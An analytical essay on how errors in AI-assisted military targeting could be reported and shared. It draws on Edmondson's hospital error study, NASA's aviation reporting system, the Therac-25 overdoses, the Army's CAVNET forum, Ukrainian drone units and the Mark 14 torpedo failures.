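Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, found higher rates of drug errors in hospital units with better leadership, the opposite of what she had expected. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two hospitals. They checked patients' charts every day, visited the wards and collected confidential reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting errors that had harmed patients and those that could have.

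Staff rated their unit in a separate survey. In units with higher error rates, staff tended to give higher ratings to the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to the unit's performance (0.76). Staff with good managers probably concealed fewer mistakes, since good managers are unlikely to have caused more.

Edmondson favoured the second explanation, and a comparison of how the errors came to light supports it. For errors known only through voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If the well-led units had really made more mistakes, the charts should have shown this too.

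Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

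Edmondson's study covered only eight units, and a direct survey measure of willingness to report did not reach her threshold for significance. She also accepts that her data can't separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected. The study therefore shows that a low error count may mean people aren't reporting errors, but not that open units are safer.

Ranking units by reported errors is risky for a military headquarters, because a unit that reports more errors may make fewer. Suppose one targeting cell makes ten errors and reports eight, while another makes thirty and reports three (the numbers are illustrative). The headquarters would probably send its inspectors to the first cell, which would teach its staff to report less. The headquarters would then take longer to see any pattern of errors that the two cells share. A general order to speak up may not fix this, because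 Edmondson found that reporting differed between groups of four to twenty people, even within one hospital.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In US civil aviation, people can report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that aviation organisations were not sharing information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine them, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. That August it agreed to let NASA receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more freely to a third party. NASA (2021) describes the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive.

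The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can send NASA a form reporting a hazard or a mistake. The sender's name goes on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps with the time and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. Before returning the strip, staff can contact the sender with questions. They then delete everything that might identify the sender or anyone else named in the report. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly alerts the FAA and other interested parties without giving names. It also publishes periodic findings for the whole industry. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

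The sender gets something in return. If the FAA finds out from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence for it, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and
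- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, especially if they suspect that someone else saw the mistake, and AOPA notes that many file for this reason. Only the person named on the strip is protected. Gilbert (2007) explains in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* that some captains had filed one report for themselves and their first officer, and NASA told them to file separately. NASA also wanted separate reports because several accounts of an incident give a fuller picture. Whoever counts the reports has to recognise that they describe the same event.

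Some of these features would suit AI-assisted targeting. The ten-day limit runs from when the person learns of the mistake, which would matter in war because evidence of a wrong strike may take months to arrive. Removing identities would be harder because engineers need the software version, the time and the original input to trace a fault in a model, and these details will often be enough to identify the unit and perhaps the officer. An independent office could match each report to the system's log and then pass on only the technical details, but its staff would need access to classified records.

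### Near-miss reporting in the US military

*Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near-Miss Reporting* (Nana, Schleeter and colleagues, 2025) examines how the Department of Defense handles near-miss data, how companies and other government bodies do it, and what the department should change. The department's safety office commissioned the study from CNA, a research organisation. The researchers compared the information that different systems collect. They also spoke with 13 outside experts from industries including health care, transport and construction, and with six experts on the armed services' own systems.

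Military safety reporting is scattered across separate systems. Nana and colleagues examined six: general safety databases for the Army and the Air Force, and systems for bird strikes and other hazards, faults in airdrop equipment, Navy cranes, and safety reports from Air Force aviators. None is dedicated to targeting software. An officer who rejects a bad recommendation might be able to use one of the general databases, but a form designed for vehicle crashes and falls may have no field for the model's version or the image it misread.

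Information that does reach these systems can be hard to combine. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018), a review by the US Congress's audit office, examined 35 items of information that the services had agreed to provide about every aviation mishap. Depending on the service, safety centres did not collect standardised data for 10 to 17 of these items, so Pentagon staff had to spend time reworking and interpreting the records. These gaps existed even though aircraft crashes are rare and well documented and the services had agreed on what to record. For AI errors, which are less familiar and probably more frequent, the services would start with less documentation and less agreement on what to record.

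### Protection from punishment and possible war crimes

An officer who reports that an AI-assisted strike killed a family may be describing a war crime, whereas a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude has usually hurt nobody. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to try them or hand them over for trial. If a safety report brought immunity, a guilty officer could file one to escape prosecution. A commander could also send embarrassing cases into a confidential channel where neither prosecutors nor the victims' relatives would see them.

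Supporters of non-punitive reporting can reply that it need not cover such cases. NASA screens every report and sends those that describe crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the names attached. The FAA can also act on evidence from other sources. Under similar rules, a military prosecutor could still use the strike video, the system's log and other witnesses' testimony. The rules would protect only the officer's own report, and only if the officer had made an honest mistake.

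One way to make operators less afraid to report errors is to keep safety inquiries separate from legal ones. After a serious crash, the US Air Force typically holds both. A safety board looks for the cause and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, while a separate accident board gathers its own evidence for legal purposes. Militaries could do the same after a mistaken strike, although the two inquiries might compete for the same few witnesses.

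These replies work well for near misses but less well for strikes that killed people. NASA forwards accident reports with names attached, and the FAA's waiver does not cover accidents. A military copy of these rules would therefore protect an officer who rejected a bad recommendation, but not one who approved it and later learned that the dead were civilians. Reports of rejected recommendations would still be useful, because the same fault in a model can cause both near misses and deadly strikes. But officers would have little reason to report the cases where they know most about what went wrong.

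It is also hard to define in advance what separates an honest mistake from a reckless one. Suppose an officer approves sixty AI recommendations in an hour and three turn out to be wrong. Each mistake was inadvertent, but a prosecutor might call the pace reckless. The FAA's conditions were written for individual violations and don't resolve this question, so a military rule would need its own definition of recklessness. Without one, the officer must guess how a lawyer will judge the strike before deciding whether to report it. Senior officers may be responsible if they ordered the pace, or if procedures told staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warranted. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures. Protecting the operator's report in such cases could help investigators find the people most responsible.

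The threat of punishment has not reliably produced accountability. Hathaway and Khan studied files from Iraq and Syria and found that few of the incidents the military judged credible led to a full investigation. A protected reporting channel might hide some wrongdoing, but without one, prosecutors may never hear of the strike. Some proposals would write the protection into law so that it doesn't depend on one commander's goodwill.

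### Reports that are wrong

Operators who report errors honestly may still blame the software for something it got right. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes an AI system that trains emergency call-takers in Nashville by playing distressed callers and grading the trainees. Over six months, 190 people used it in 1,120 sessions, and they could report errors at any time. Quality assurance staff checked the reports against recordings and activity logs. They found that in 28.24 percent of the reports, the trainee had made a mistake and the system had graded it correctly.

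One trainee complained that the system had given no credit for verifying an address. The protocol required trainees to confirm the spelling and ask about cross-streets, but the recording showed that this trainee had only asked for the address. According to Chen and Ma, the trainee sincerely believed that asking was the same as verifying. Trainees also blamed the system more often in harder scenarios. If soldiers do the same, reports will increase when the fighting gets worse, even if the software is not failing more often.

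These figures come from one agency, and the researchers were judging complaints about a system they had built. Trainees also have a motive to dispute a bad grade, which an officer rejecting a target may not have. But the check evidently did not attribute most of the reports to trainee mistakes, so a developer who dismissed every complaint as user error would have been wrong about many of them. Chen and Ma recommend sending complaints to independent experts before any engineer changes the system, and recording whether each complaint came from a system failure or a trainee's mistake.

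Military reviewers would often find this harder than the Nashville staff, who had complete recordings and 1,651 written requirements to check them against. Someone reviewing a strike may have only a few seconds of video and no way to establish who was killed. The military called many unmatched allegations in Iraq and Syria "non-credible", but it would need to keep some reports open as unresolved instead.

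Acting on a false report can also be dangerous if it leads a unit to stop trusting a system that works. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of misplaced distrust. They say Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the identification, the reverse of Crootof's reading. If they are right, a sailor who sincerely reported afterwards that Aegis had misidentified the aircraft would have been wrong.

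Reports that turn out to be mistaken are still worth keeping. If one trainee confuses asking for an address with verifying it, a trainer can correct them, but if thirty do, the instructions or the screen may be misleading them. Similarly, if officers at several headquarters misread the same symbol, the way people use the model is producing a systematic error, even though the model itself may be fine.

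## Communication between units at the same level

An officer who suspects that the software has misidentified a building may not be sure enough to file a report, because the officer might have misread the screen. The officer can still ask someone doing the same job elsewhere whether they have seen the same thing. Kwik calls this horizontal communication. It might take place through a phone call between two targeting cells, a message board, a chat group, or a yearly meeting of everyone who uses a particular system.

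A message to a neighbouring unit travels faster than a formal report because it doesn't have to wait for each headquarters on the way up and back down. Peers also pass on details that formal reports leave out. Major Patrick Michaelis, who founded a message board for US officers in Baghdad, gave an example in Frontline's *Innovating and Improvising*, an interview published in February 2005. The Army's systems were good at showing everyone that a unit had searched a house and detained one man, but they left out that the man had been away, that three soldiers had waited inside while their vehicles moved out of sight, and that he had come home 25 minutes later. In AI-assisted targeting, the formal record might show only "recommendation rejected", while a colleague would want to know that the supposed rocket store was a bakery with gas cylinders in the yard.

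Anyone who files a formal report also has to claim that something went wrong, and may have to defend that claim. One odd result is reason enough to ask colleagues whether the same thing has happened to them, because asking doesn't require such a claim. If two colleagues say yes, all three have much better grounds for a report.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients. A normal treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and several of these patients probably received more than 13,000. Older machines had independent hardware that blocked the beam if a part was out of place, but AECL relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25.

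AECL had installed only eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct what happened and what the other clinics knew at each stage.

| Date | Event | What other clinics heard |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Overdose in Marietta, Georgia | Nothing |
| July 1985 | Overdose in Hamilton, Ontario; AECL suspects a faulty switch | To check the position of a turntable by eye; users say nobody told them of an injury |
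| December 1985 | Overdose in Yakima, Washington | Nothing; AECL tells Yakima it apparently has no similar cases |
| March 1986 | Overdose in Tyler, Texas | Nothing; AECL tells Tyler it knows of no other overdoses, according to the hospital's physicist |
| April 1986 | Second overdose in Tyler; the physicist reproduces the fault | To disable one key; news of the accidents also spreads between users |
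| January 1987 | Second overdose in Yakima, from a different fault | To check the turntable again, then detailed instructions nine days after the accident |

After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, the engineers told him it could not. AECL's quality assurance manager later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that Still had asked "some rather odd questions". If Still had also asked the other clinics, they would have had no similar accident to report, but staff in Hamilton might have remembered his question seven weeks later, when their own patient complained of burning.

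To explain their patient's striped burn, the staff in Yakima considered her chemotherapy and even x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they asked AECL, it replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury. AECL had also claimed that its changes after the Hamilton accident made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Leveson and Turner point out that the staff had no reason to keep looking, because AECL had told them there were no other incidents. If the staff had called the hospital in Hamilton, they would have learned of the earlier accident and had a reason to continue.

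In Tyler, AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem. An outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April 1986. Four days later it overdosed a second patient. Both Tyler patients died of their injuries. The physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered entering the wrong type of beam and quickly correcting it. If an operator made this correction within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the change, and the machine could fire with settings that didn't match the equipment in the beam's path. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type. Hager and the operator found the fault without any comparison between hospitals.

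Communication between users helped show that the fault also existed in an older model, the Therac-20. Its users heard about the Tyler accidents informally from Therac-25 users and began testing their own machines. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, when a new class of students started using it, and then worked normally for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. It took Borger two months to link the blown fuses to the software error that had caused the Tyler accidents. The Therac-20 still had its protective hardware, so the error had never hurt anyone. Borger told the FDA, which warned the other Therac-20 users.

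A Therac-25 user group first met in the summer of 1986. Its members complained that AECL gave them incomplete information, and the company's representative replied that it did not want to spread rumours. Some users described safety devices they had added to their own machines. The group's newsletters carried Still's list of eight major problems, including "phantom tables", stand-in values that the software could use without the operator knowing. In February 1987, the FDA listed phantom tables among the defects AECL had to correct. The users may have prompted this, but Leveson and Turner do not trace how the FDA learned of the problem.

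The group had existed for about five months when the second Yakima overdose occurred. Its members could hardly have found the cause by comparing notes, because a counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check if the operator pressed a button at that instant. But AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which AECL had not yet installed, would have prevented the accident.

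In March 1987, the users met again with AECL and the American and Canadian regulators. They reviewed all six accidents, ranked the changes they wanted and, according to a Canadian regulator, agreed on a plan in one day. AECL later adopted three of the hardware changes users had requested. It refused to show them the source code, and said the machine lacked the memory to record an audit trail. Leveson and Turner conclude that users found the problems and forced AECL to respond. The regulators also deserve some credit, since the FDA had twice declared the machine defective and asked AECL to recommend that customers stop using it routinely.

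### CompanyCommand and CAVNET

The US Army's CompanyCommand was an online forum where officers in charge of companies, units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers, could ask one another for advice. Government Executive's *Linked in the Fight* (2005), an admiring review of a book about the forum, describes officers in Iraq asking how to write to a dead soldier's family or protect a Humvee against roadside bombs. Officers could ask people who had done the job for this kind of help without admitting a mistake. The officers who ran the forum also turned members' ideas into articles, such as CompanyCommand (2007), which presents a former commander's advice on soldiers' mental wounds.

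Michaelis had run a similar site for platoon leaders as a hobby. In April 2004 he opened CAVNET, a message board on the military's classified network for the 1st Cavalry Division in Baghdad. It had a narrower scope than CompanyCommand and a more urgent purpose, which the division's commander described as preparing for "the next patrol, not the next war".

His best-known example is a bomb that insurgents hid behind a poster of the cleric Moqtada al-Sadr and rigged to explode when soldiers tore the poster down. A leader whose unit had encountered such a bomb posted a description of it. An officer across the city, whose soldiers also removed posters, read the description and briefed them before a patrol. One of the soldiers saw a matching poster and called a bomb disposal team, which found explosives behind it.

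A warning about software could spread in the same way. An officer who reads that the software mislabels ambulance depots can look more carefully at the next depot. The problem would be harder to discover, however, because a wrong label is less obvious than a bomb exploding, and someone has to notice it before they can post about it.

A connection at each battalion headquarters, one level above the companies, was not enough, though Michaelis had initially assumed it would be. He compared using it to having to walk into the boss's office to check e-mail. Having to do that would be an even bigger obstacle for someone asking whether anyone else's software had picked out a civilian house. The division connected more company command posts directly, raising the share with access from about 2 percent in August 2004 to about 50 percent by early 2005. Michaelis also thought the board would be useless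 unless a commander could log on, read, post and leave within about ten minutes.

The moderators mattered because one unit's idea could be illegal or dangerous for another to copy. Michaelis describes a soldier who stopped an erratic driver by pointing a pistol's laser at his chest instead of firing a warning shot. Military lawyers checked every CAVNET post for conflicts with the rules on using force. On his earlier site, Michaelis had trusted members to correct one another, but he thought this too risky in combat. The Battle Command Knowledge System, another set of Army forums, gave each topic a facilitator, usually a retired officer or sergeant from the relevant field, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers’ Online Chats Produce Valuable Army Knowledge, Colonel Says*.

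The evidence that CAVNET prevented harm is weak. Michaelis reports about 50,000 message views a month. The target audience was 220 company commanders, but intelligence staff and the division's replacements used the board too. Where every company had access, he says, more than 85 percent used it daily and two-thirds of battalions put material from it into their daily orders. These figures measure use, and they come from the person who built the system. Some companies got access months before others, so the Army could have compared their losses to roadside bombs, adjusting for how dangerous their districts were. Michaelis offers no such comparison, only the poster story and one about a platoon leader who learned from another unit's notes on snipers.

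Even popular forums can be at risk of closing. Small Wars Journal's *Goodbye CompanyCommand.com?* (2009) relayed an unconfirmed e-mail report that budget cuts might close CompanyCommand. When a forum closes, its old warnings are lost unless someone archives them.

### Ukrainian drone units and their suppliers

In Ukraine, soldiers often talk directly to the people who build their equipment. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a July 2022 news report about two volunteer engineers who built an AI program to find camouflaged targets, worked on it with soldiers at the front and put it into use within weeks. CSIS contrasts this with American contractors, who may speak to users briefly and return months or years later with a tool that doesn't fit. Users are busy, and many struggle to describe what they need in terms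 a developer can use.

By 2026, at least one large Ukrainian formation, the Azov Corps, had a technology liaison, Mykyta Puz. He says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops lay out what defense companies get wrong and right* (2026) that he judges companies by whether they listen to feedback, "good or bad", and adapt quickly. One company offered him a fast interceptor drone with a large wingspan. Puz saw a problem that was obvious from the front but that the designers had apparently missed. The drone would look like a Russian Shahed attack drone on radar, so Ukrainian forces would shoot it down.

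Claims about how quickly products improve are harder to assess. Tech Force in UA and KI Insights promise in their catalogue that equipment changes almost weekly in response to battlefield feedback. This may be true, but the catalogue is meant to attract investors and partners, and the manufacturers supplied all the data. A count of new versions doesn't show how many fixed a fault that soldiers had reported. The Royal Australian Air Force also credits direct contact with faster improvements and quicker replacement of parts, but only in a summary of someone else's article.

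Public evidence indicates that units and equipment makers talk directly and that some products change as a result. There is much less evidence on whether other units hear about the faults. Snake Island Institute's *Ukraine's Defense Industry by the Numbers* (2026) says that front-line units do a significant share of equipment improvement, and that much of this work is not public. Outsiders therefore can't count the chat groups or tell how often an operator sends a maker the video of a failed strike and asks for a software change.

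Such a video could be more useful than any form, because the engineer would see what the operator saw. But if it stays in a private chat, a neighbouring brigade with the same drone learns nothing from it. Only the maker could then notice that several units had the same complaint. AECL was in this position in 1986, when it told Yakima that it had no similar cases.

The size of the industry makes comparison harder still. In 2025, more than 500 Ukrainian companies made a total of 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. If twenty companies bought the same faulty target-recognition module, each might receive two or three complaints and look for the cause in its own product. Rapid changes would add to the confusion, because two units with the same model of drone might be running different software.

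Incentives may also affect whether units share their failures. Farrell's *Russia's expanding drone forces passes 100,000 personnel, copies Ukrainian example, Magyar says* reports that Ukraine rewards its top drone units for successful operations with points they can spend on more drones and other equipment. If writing up a failure for other units earns nothing, a tired crew has a reason to skip it.

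### How peer channels fail

AECL had some reason to worry about rumours. An untested story can make people distrust a system that works, and in wartime they may have to replace it with something worse. But official explanations can be just as unreliable. AECL blamed a switch in Hamilton and suggested an electrical fault in Tyler, but could demonstrate neither. The hospitals gave these explanations more weight because they came from the manufacturer. A good post therefore separates what the writer saw from what the writer thinks caused it, and official notices should do the same.

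Local workarounds can hide a fault from the people who could fix it. The Therac-25 clinic in Vancouver added its own safety device, and another in Halifax installed a better radiation monitor. These changes probably made patients at those clinics safer but did nothing for patients elsewhere. The Vancouver staff told AECL about their device, but AECL called it redundant. In a targeting cell, a workaround might be just a habit, such as ignoring every vehicle park that the software finds near a hospital. The cell would stop complaining, and the developer might conclude that the problem had gone away. When the experienced officers left, their replacements would trust those recommendations. Michaelis had noticed a similar loss in the Army before he went to Iraq. Company-level leaders left command with a CD of material they had created and collected, and it usually reached no one else.

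One event can also look like several. A Baghdad officer might have read about the poster bomb on CAVNET, then in the battalion's orders, and again in an intelligence summary. If each version left out the date and street, the officer could reasonably have counted three bombs. A headquarters that counted a single software error three times could withdraw a good system, or look for a common cause behind what it believed were three separate incidents.

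Secrecy prevents some comparisons. A company without a connection to the classified network could not read CAVNET, and slow links made the site hard to use from the United States. Contractors often can't see classified data. CSIS suggests that programme managers may sometimes be able to share only the unclassified parts with developers. Legal risk can have a similar effect. Leveson and Turner say that fear of liability makes it hard to learn the details of serious engineering mistakes. By the time staff at Yakima were looking for similar injuries, the Marietta patient had sued both her hospital and AECL, so lawyers might already have told the physicist at Marietta not to talk.

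Peers who overlook the same problem can reassure one another that nothing is wrong. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, stopped so often that operators treated its error messages as a nuisance. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to them, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If the two had discussed the stops, they would probably have agreed that they were normal.

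The blown fuses in Chicago suggest a partial remedy. Borger had an older machine with independent hardware, and students who used it in ways that experienced staff did not. Similarly, a targeting cell might learn more from a unit with different sensors, or from newcomers, than from another cell with the same habits. Terrain also matters. CSIS notes that early work on Project Maven relied heavily on images of deserts in Africa and the Middle East, and that the system would need more work to perform as well elsewhere. If a unit in a European forest asks about a strange label, a desert unit can truthfully reply that the system works fine there, but that offers little reassurance about how it works in the forest.

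### Features that would help

A common record format would make it easier to tell whether two people are describing the same fault. The Therac-25 cases show that the format should include the effects on people as well as the machine's readings. In Hamilton the machine displayed "no dose", and in Tyler it showed 6 units delivered out of 202, so a form that recorded only the readings would have suggested that the patients had received too little radiation. The most useful similarity was that patients in Marietta, Hamilton and Tyler described heat, burning or an electric shock during or just after treatment.

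A record of an AI error should therefore include evidence from outside the software, such as an officer's knowledge of the town or a call from someone at the site. It also needs the system's name and version, the image or other input, what the software recommended, and the time and place of the original event. The writer should say whether they saw the event or heard about it. The software could fill in most of the technical fields to keep the task within Michaelis's ten minutes.

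Each forum also needs a moderator who can merge duplicate reports, ask for missing details and mark unconfirmed claims. CAVNET's lawyers could judge whether a tactic broke the rules, but they could not have judged whether an image classifier was at fault, so a forum about AI errors would also need someone with technical knowledge. Moderation doesn't have to delay urgent warnings, since new posts appeared on CAVNET immediately while lawyers monitored them.

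A search tool lets someone find a question that a colleague asked months earlier. CAVNET sorted posts into more than 30 categories and kept later additions with the original, which made old questions easier to find than in a chat where messages scroll out of sight. People should be able to search by symptom, since they usually won't know the cause. In July 1985, someone in Hamilton could have searched for "burning", even though Hager had not yet discovered the software error.

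Finally, someone has to take the forum's findings to a person who can change the system. Borger's discovery helped every Therac-20 user because he took it to the FDA, which had the authority to warn them all and knew their addresses. The Vancouver clinic took its safety device to AECL, which could have added it to every machine but chose not to. American submarine crews in the Second World War also had trouble persuading the people responsible for their torpedoes that the weapons were faulty. A moderator should therefore be able to send a report to both the developer and an authority that can restrict the system's use. The moderator should also tell the unit that raised the problem what each of them decided.

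## Reporting up the chain of command

An officer who stops trusting a piece of software usually can't withdraw it from anyone else. To get it withdrawn, the officer's report has to reach a headquarters, and several people handle it on the way. Suppose an officer writes that the software labelled a grain store as an ammunition depot and that a caller from the village corrected it. The officer's commander adds that the video link was poor that night. At brigade, a staff officer who receives thirty such reports a week condenses them into one line that reads "three misidentifications, one probably due to poor video". Each has acted reasonably, since nobody at headquarters could read every report in full. But headquarters never hears about the grain store, the one detail that might have matched a report from another brigade.

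Headquarters can add information that no unit has. It may know which units run which version of the software, how many recommendations each received and what the developer's tests found. It can also compare units that had trouble with units that didn't. In Kwik's Drone case, if platoons elsewhere fly the same drone without killing civilians by mistake, the cause of the mistaken killings probably has something to do with the region. Only someone who receives reports from both places can make that comparison.

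Because a headquarters receives reports from every platoon, it can also suppress a pattern of errors. When one platoon commander wrongly blames the operator, the other platoons' reports still go up, but all of them are lost if the officer who receives them thinks operators are careless. That officer may also work for the organisation that chose or designed the system.

Restrictions from higher command can be slow to reach units. Kwik suggests that a new legal review might bar the drones from regions where people wear distinctively patterned clothing, but he expects this to take longer than the month in which the civilians died. Headquarters can send out a request for data sooner. In the grain store example, it could ask every unit how often the software had labelled a farm building as a depot, which would recover some of the detail that the summaries left out.

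### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's trouble with the Mark 14 torpedo is a well-documented case of a headquarters resisting its own units' reports. The Mark 14 was the newest submarine torpedo in mass production when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Bureau of Ordnance in Washington was responsible for it, and the Bureau's station at Newport, Rhode Island, tested it. The torpedo had three major faults, and the chapter *Torpedoes* in the Bureau's official history describes the "diabolical way in which each defect concealed another".

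| Fault | What hid it | When the Navy dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep | Newport's depth recorder had the same error | The Bureau confirmed the error on 1 August 1942 |
| The magnetic exploder, meant to fire beneath a ship, often fired too early | Torpedoes ran too far below ships to set it off | Admiral Nimitz ordered Pacific Fleet crews to disable it on 24 June 1943 |
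| The contact exploder, meant to fire on impact, often failed in a square hit | Torpedoes passed under ships or exploded before reaching them | Submarines began leaving port with modified firing pins on 30 September 1943 |

The depth error persisted through years of testing because of where Newport put its instruments. Water flowing past a moving torpedo lowers the pressure on parts of its skin. The depth control measured pressure at one of these places, so it registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. According to the Naval Submarine League's history of American torpedoes, the recorder that checked the depth measured pressure at another such place, where the error was almost the same, so it showed the torpedo running at the correct depth. The recorder worked perfectly in a tank of still water. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as a separate check, but when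 the two results differed, it trusted the recorder. Developers could make a similar mistake with AI if they tested a model against labels that analysts had made from the same blurred video the model was given.

Newport also ran its tests with practice heads that were lighter than the real warheads. The fleet could have caught the error in exercises, but crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging anything, and nobody measured how far under they went. One clear warning came in 1938, when half of a destroyer command's torpedoes failed during an exercise off Coronado, California, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

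After the war began, submarines started missing targets they should have hit. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an account by the Navy's director of history, reports that the *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets on 24 December 1941 without a hit. Newport's tests in October 1941 had suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep. This evidence would have supported the crews' complaints, but headquarters did not pass it to the submarine commands until the Bureau's chief wrote to the Pacific submarine commander on 30 March 1942.

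Instead, in late January the Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor to inspect the crews' work. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) quotes a submarine staff officer's story about the visit. The lead inspector turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards and told the officer to lock it in place. The officer noticed, turned it round and said that they preferred attacking the enemy's ships to attacking their own. He says the inspector found no fault with the crews' procedures, yet blamed the crews in his report for all the torpedo problems. This is one participant's memory of a bitter dispute, but Cox also writes that the Bureau's first response was to blame the captains. The Navy relieved several captains of command for supposed incompetence or timidity.

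Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines in Western Australia in 1942, decided to measure the depth himself. On 20 June his crews fired Mark 14s through a fishing net in Frenchman's Bay and found from the holes that the torpedoes had run at least 11 feet too deep. The Bureau objected to his methods, so he repeated the test, got 11 feet again and asked the Bureau to run its own. After Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, Newport tested the torpedo again, and on 1 August the Bureau accepted an error of 10 feet. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production at the time.

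A torpedo could miss in combat for many reasons, such as running too deep, the captain misjudging the target's speed, or the crew preparing it badly. The Bureau could therefore always choose an explanation that cleared the weapon. A hole in a net shows how deep the torpedo ran, whatever the captain's skill. But the Bureau accepted the result only when its own staff got nearly the same one, in a test they ran after pressure from an officer they couldn't ignore.

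Once crews allowed for the depth error, many torpedoes exploded before reaching the target. Earlier, they had passed so far below ships that the magnetic exploder often did not react. Now they entered a ship's magnetic field at a shallower depth and some distance from the hull, and the exploder might fire as much as 50 feet short. Submariners estimated that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, concluded that no more than 2 percent did. Submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942, according to Defense Media Network, so the estimates would mean about 144 early explosions that year or at most about 29. Neither estimate is reliable, because an early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope.

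The exploder's performance also varied with latitude. It worked best where the Earth's magnetic field points steeply downwards, as it does at Newport, and worse near the equator, where the field is almost level. Newport had done most of its testing at one magnetic latitude. A headquarters could have looked for this fault by sorting reports by latitude, if somebody had thought latitude might matter.

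The Bureau responded with more instructions. In May 1943 it proposed that the exploder become active 700 yards from the submarine instead of 450, which King called unacceptable. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, had decoded Japanese radio messages describing premature explosions, in addition to his captains' reports. The messages strengthened his evidence because the Japanese had no stake in the argument between the fleet and the Bureau. On 24 June (24 July according to *Torpedoes*), Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to disable the magnetic feature. The next day the Bureau asked him why, according to a second Naval Submarine League article on the dispute. He replied that the exploder was "ineffective" and that crews could not practically choose the firing conditions the Bureau recommended.

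Submarines in the southwest Pacific, outside Nimitz's command, kept using the exploder for at least five more months. Their commander, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, had helped develop it. *Torpedoes* gives a kinder explanation of his position, that he was not satisfied with the device but feared the Navy would abandon a promising idea if everyone switched it off.

With the magnetic feature disabled, crews depended on the contact exploder, and its failures became obvious. Yet a mid-1943 report from the Pacific submarine command to the Bureau listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. *Torpedoes* acknowledges that the official reports were inaccurate. One likely reason is that captains had recorded many duds as misses, since they saw no explosion in either case. The Bureau also had some evidence that crews were at fault, because some captains reported hits with more than 60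 percent of their torpedoes and others with less than 10 percent, using the same equipment in the same theatre.

On 24 July 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* found a huge Japanese tanker and stopped it with its first two groups of torpedoes. The captain, Dan Daspit, kept firing from close range and an ideal angle. He fired 15 torpedoes in all and claimed 12 hits, but none exploded after the first two groups. He took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found it in good condition. Daspit's report was unusually convincing because the tanker was standing still, so a misjudged speed or course could not explain the failures.

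Lockwood had torpedoes fired at a Hawaiian cliff, and a diver helped to recover one that had failed to explode. His staff also dropped ten dummy warheads onto a steel plate from 90 feet, and seven failed. They found that a square hit at the Mark 14's high speed bent the firing pin's guides. Glancing hits were gentler, so the captains with the best aim had the most duds. The Bureau got the same result when it fired torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay, and this time it responded quickly, combining the fleet's lighter firing pin with a stronger spring. The first submarine with a full load of modified torpedoes sailed almost 22 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

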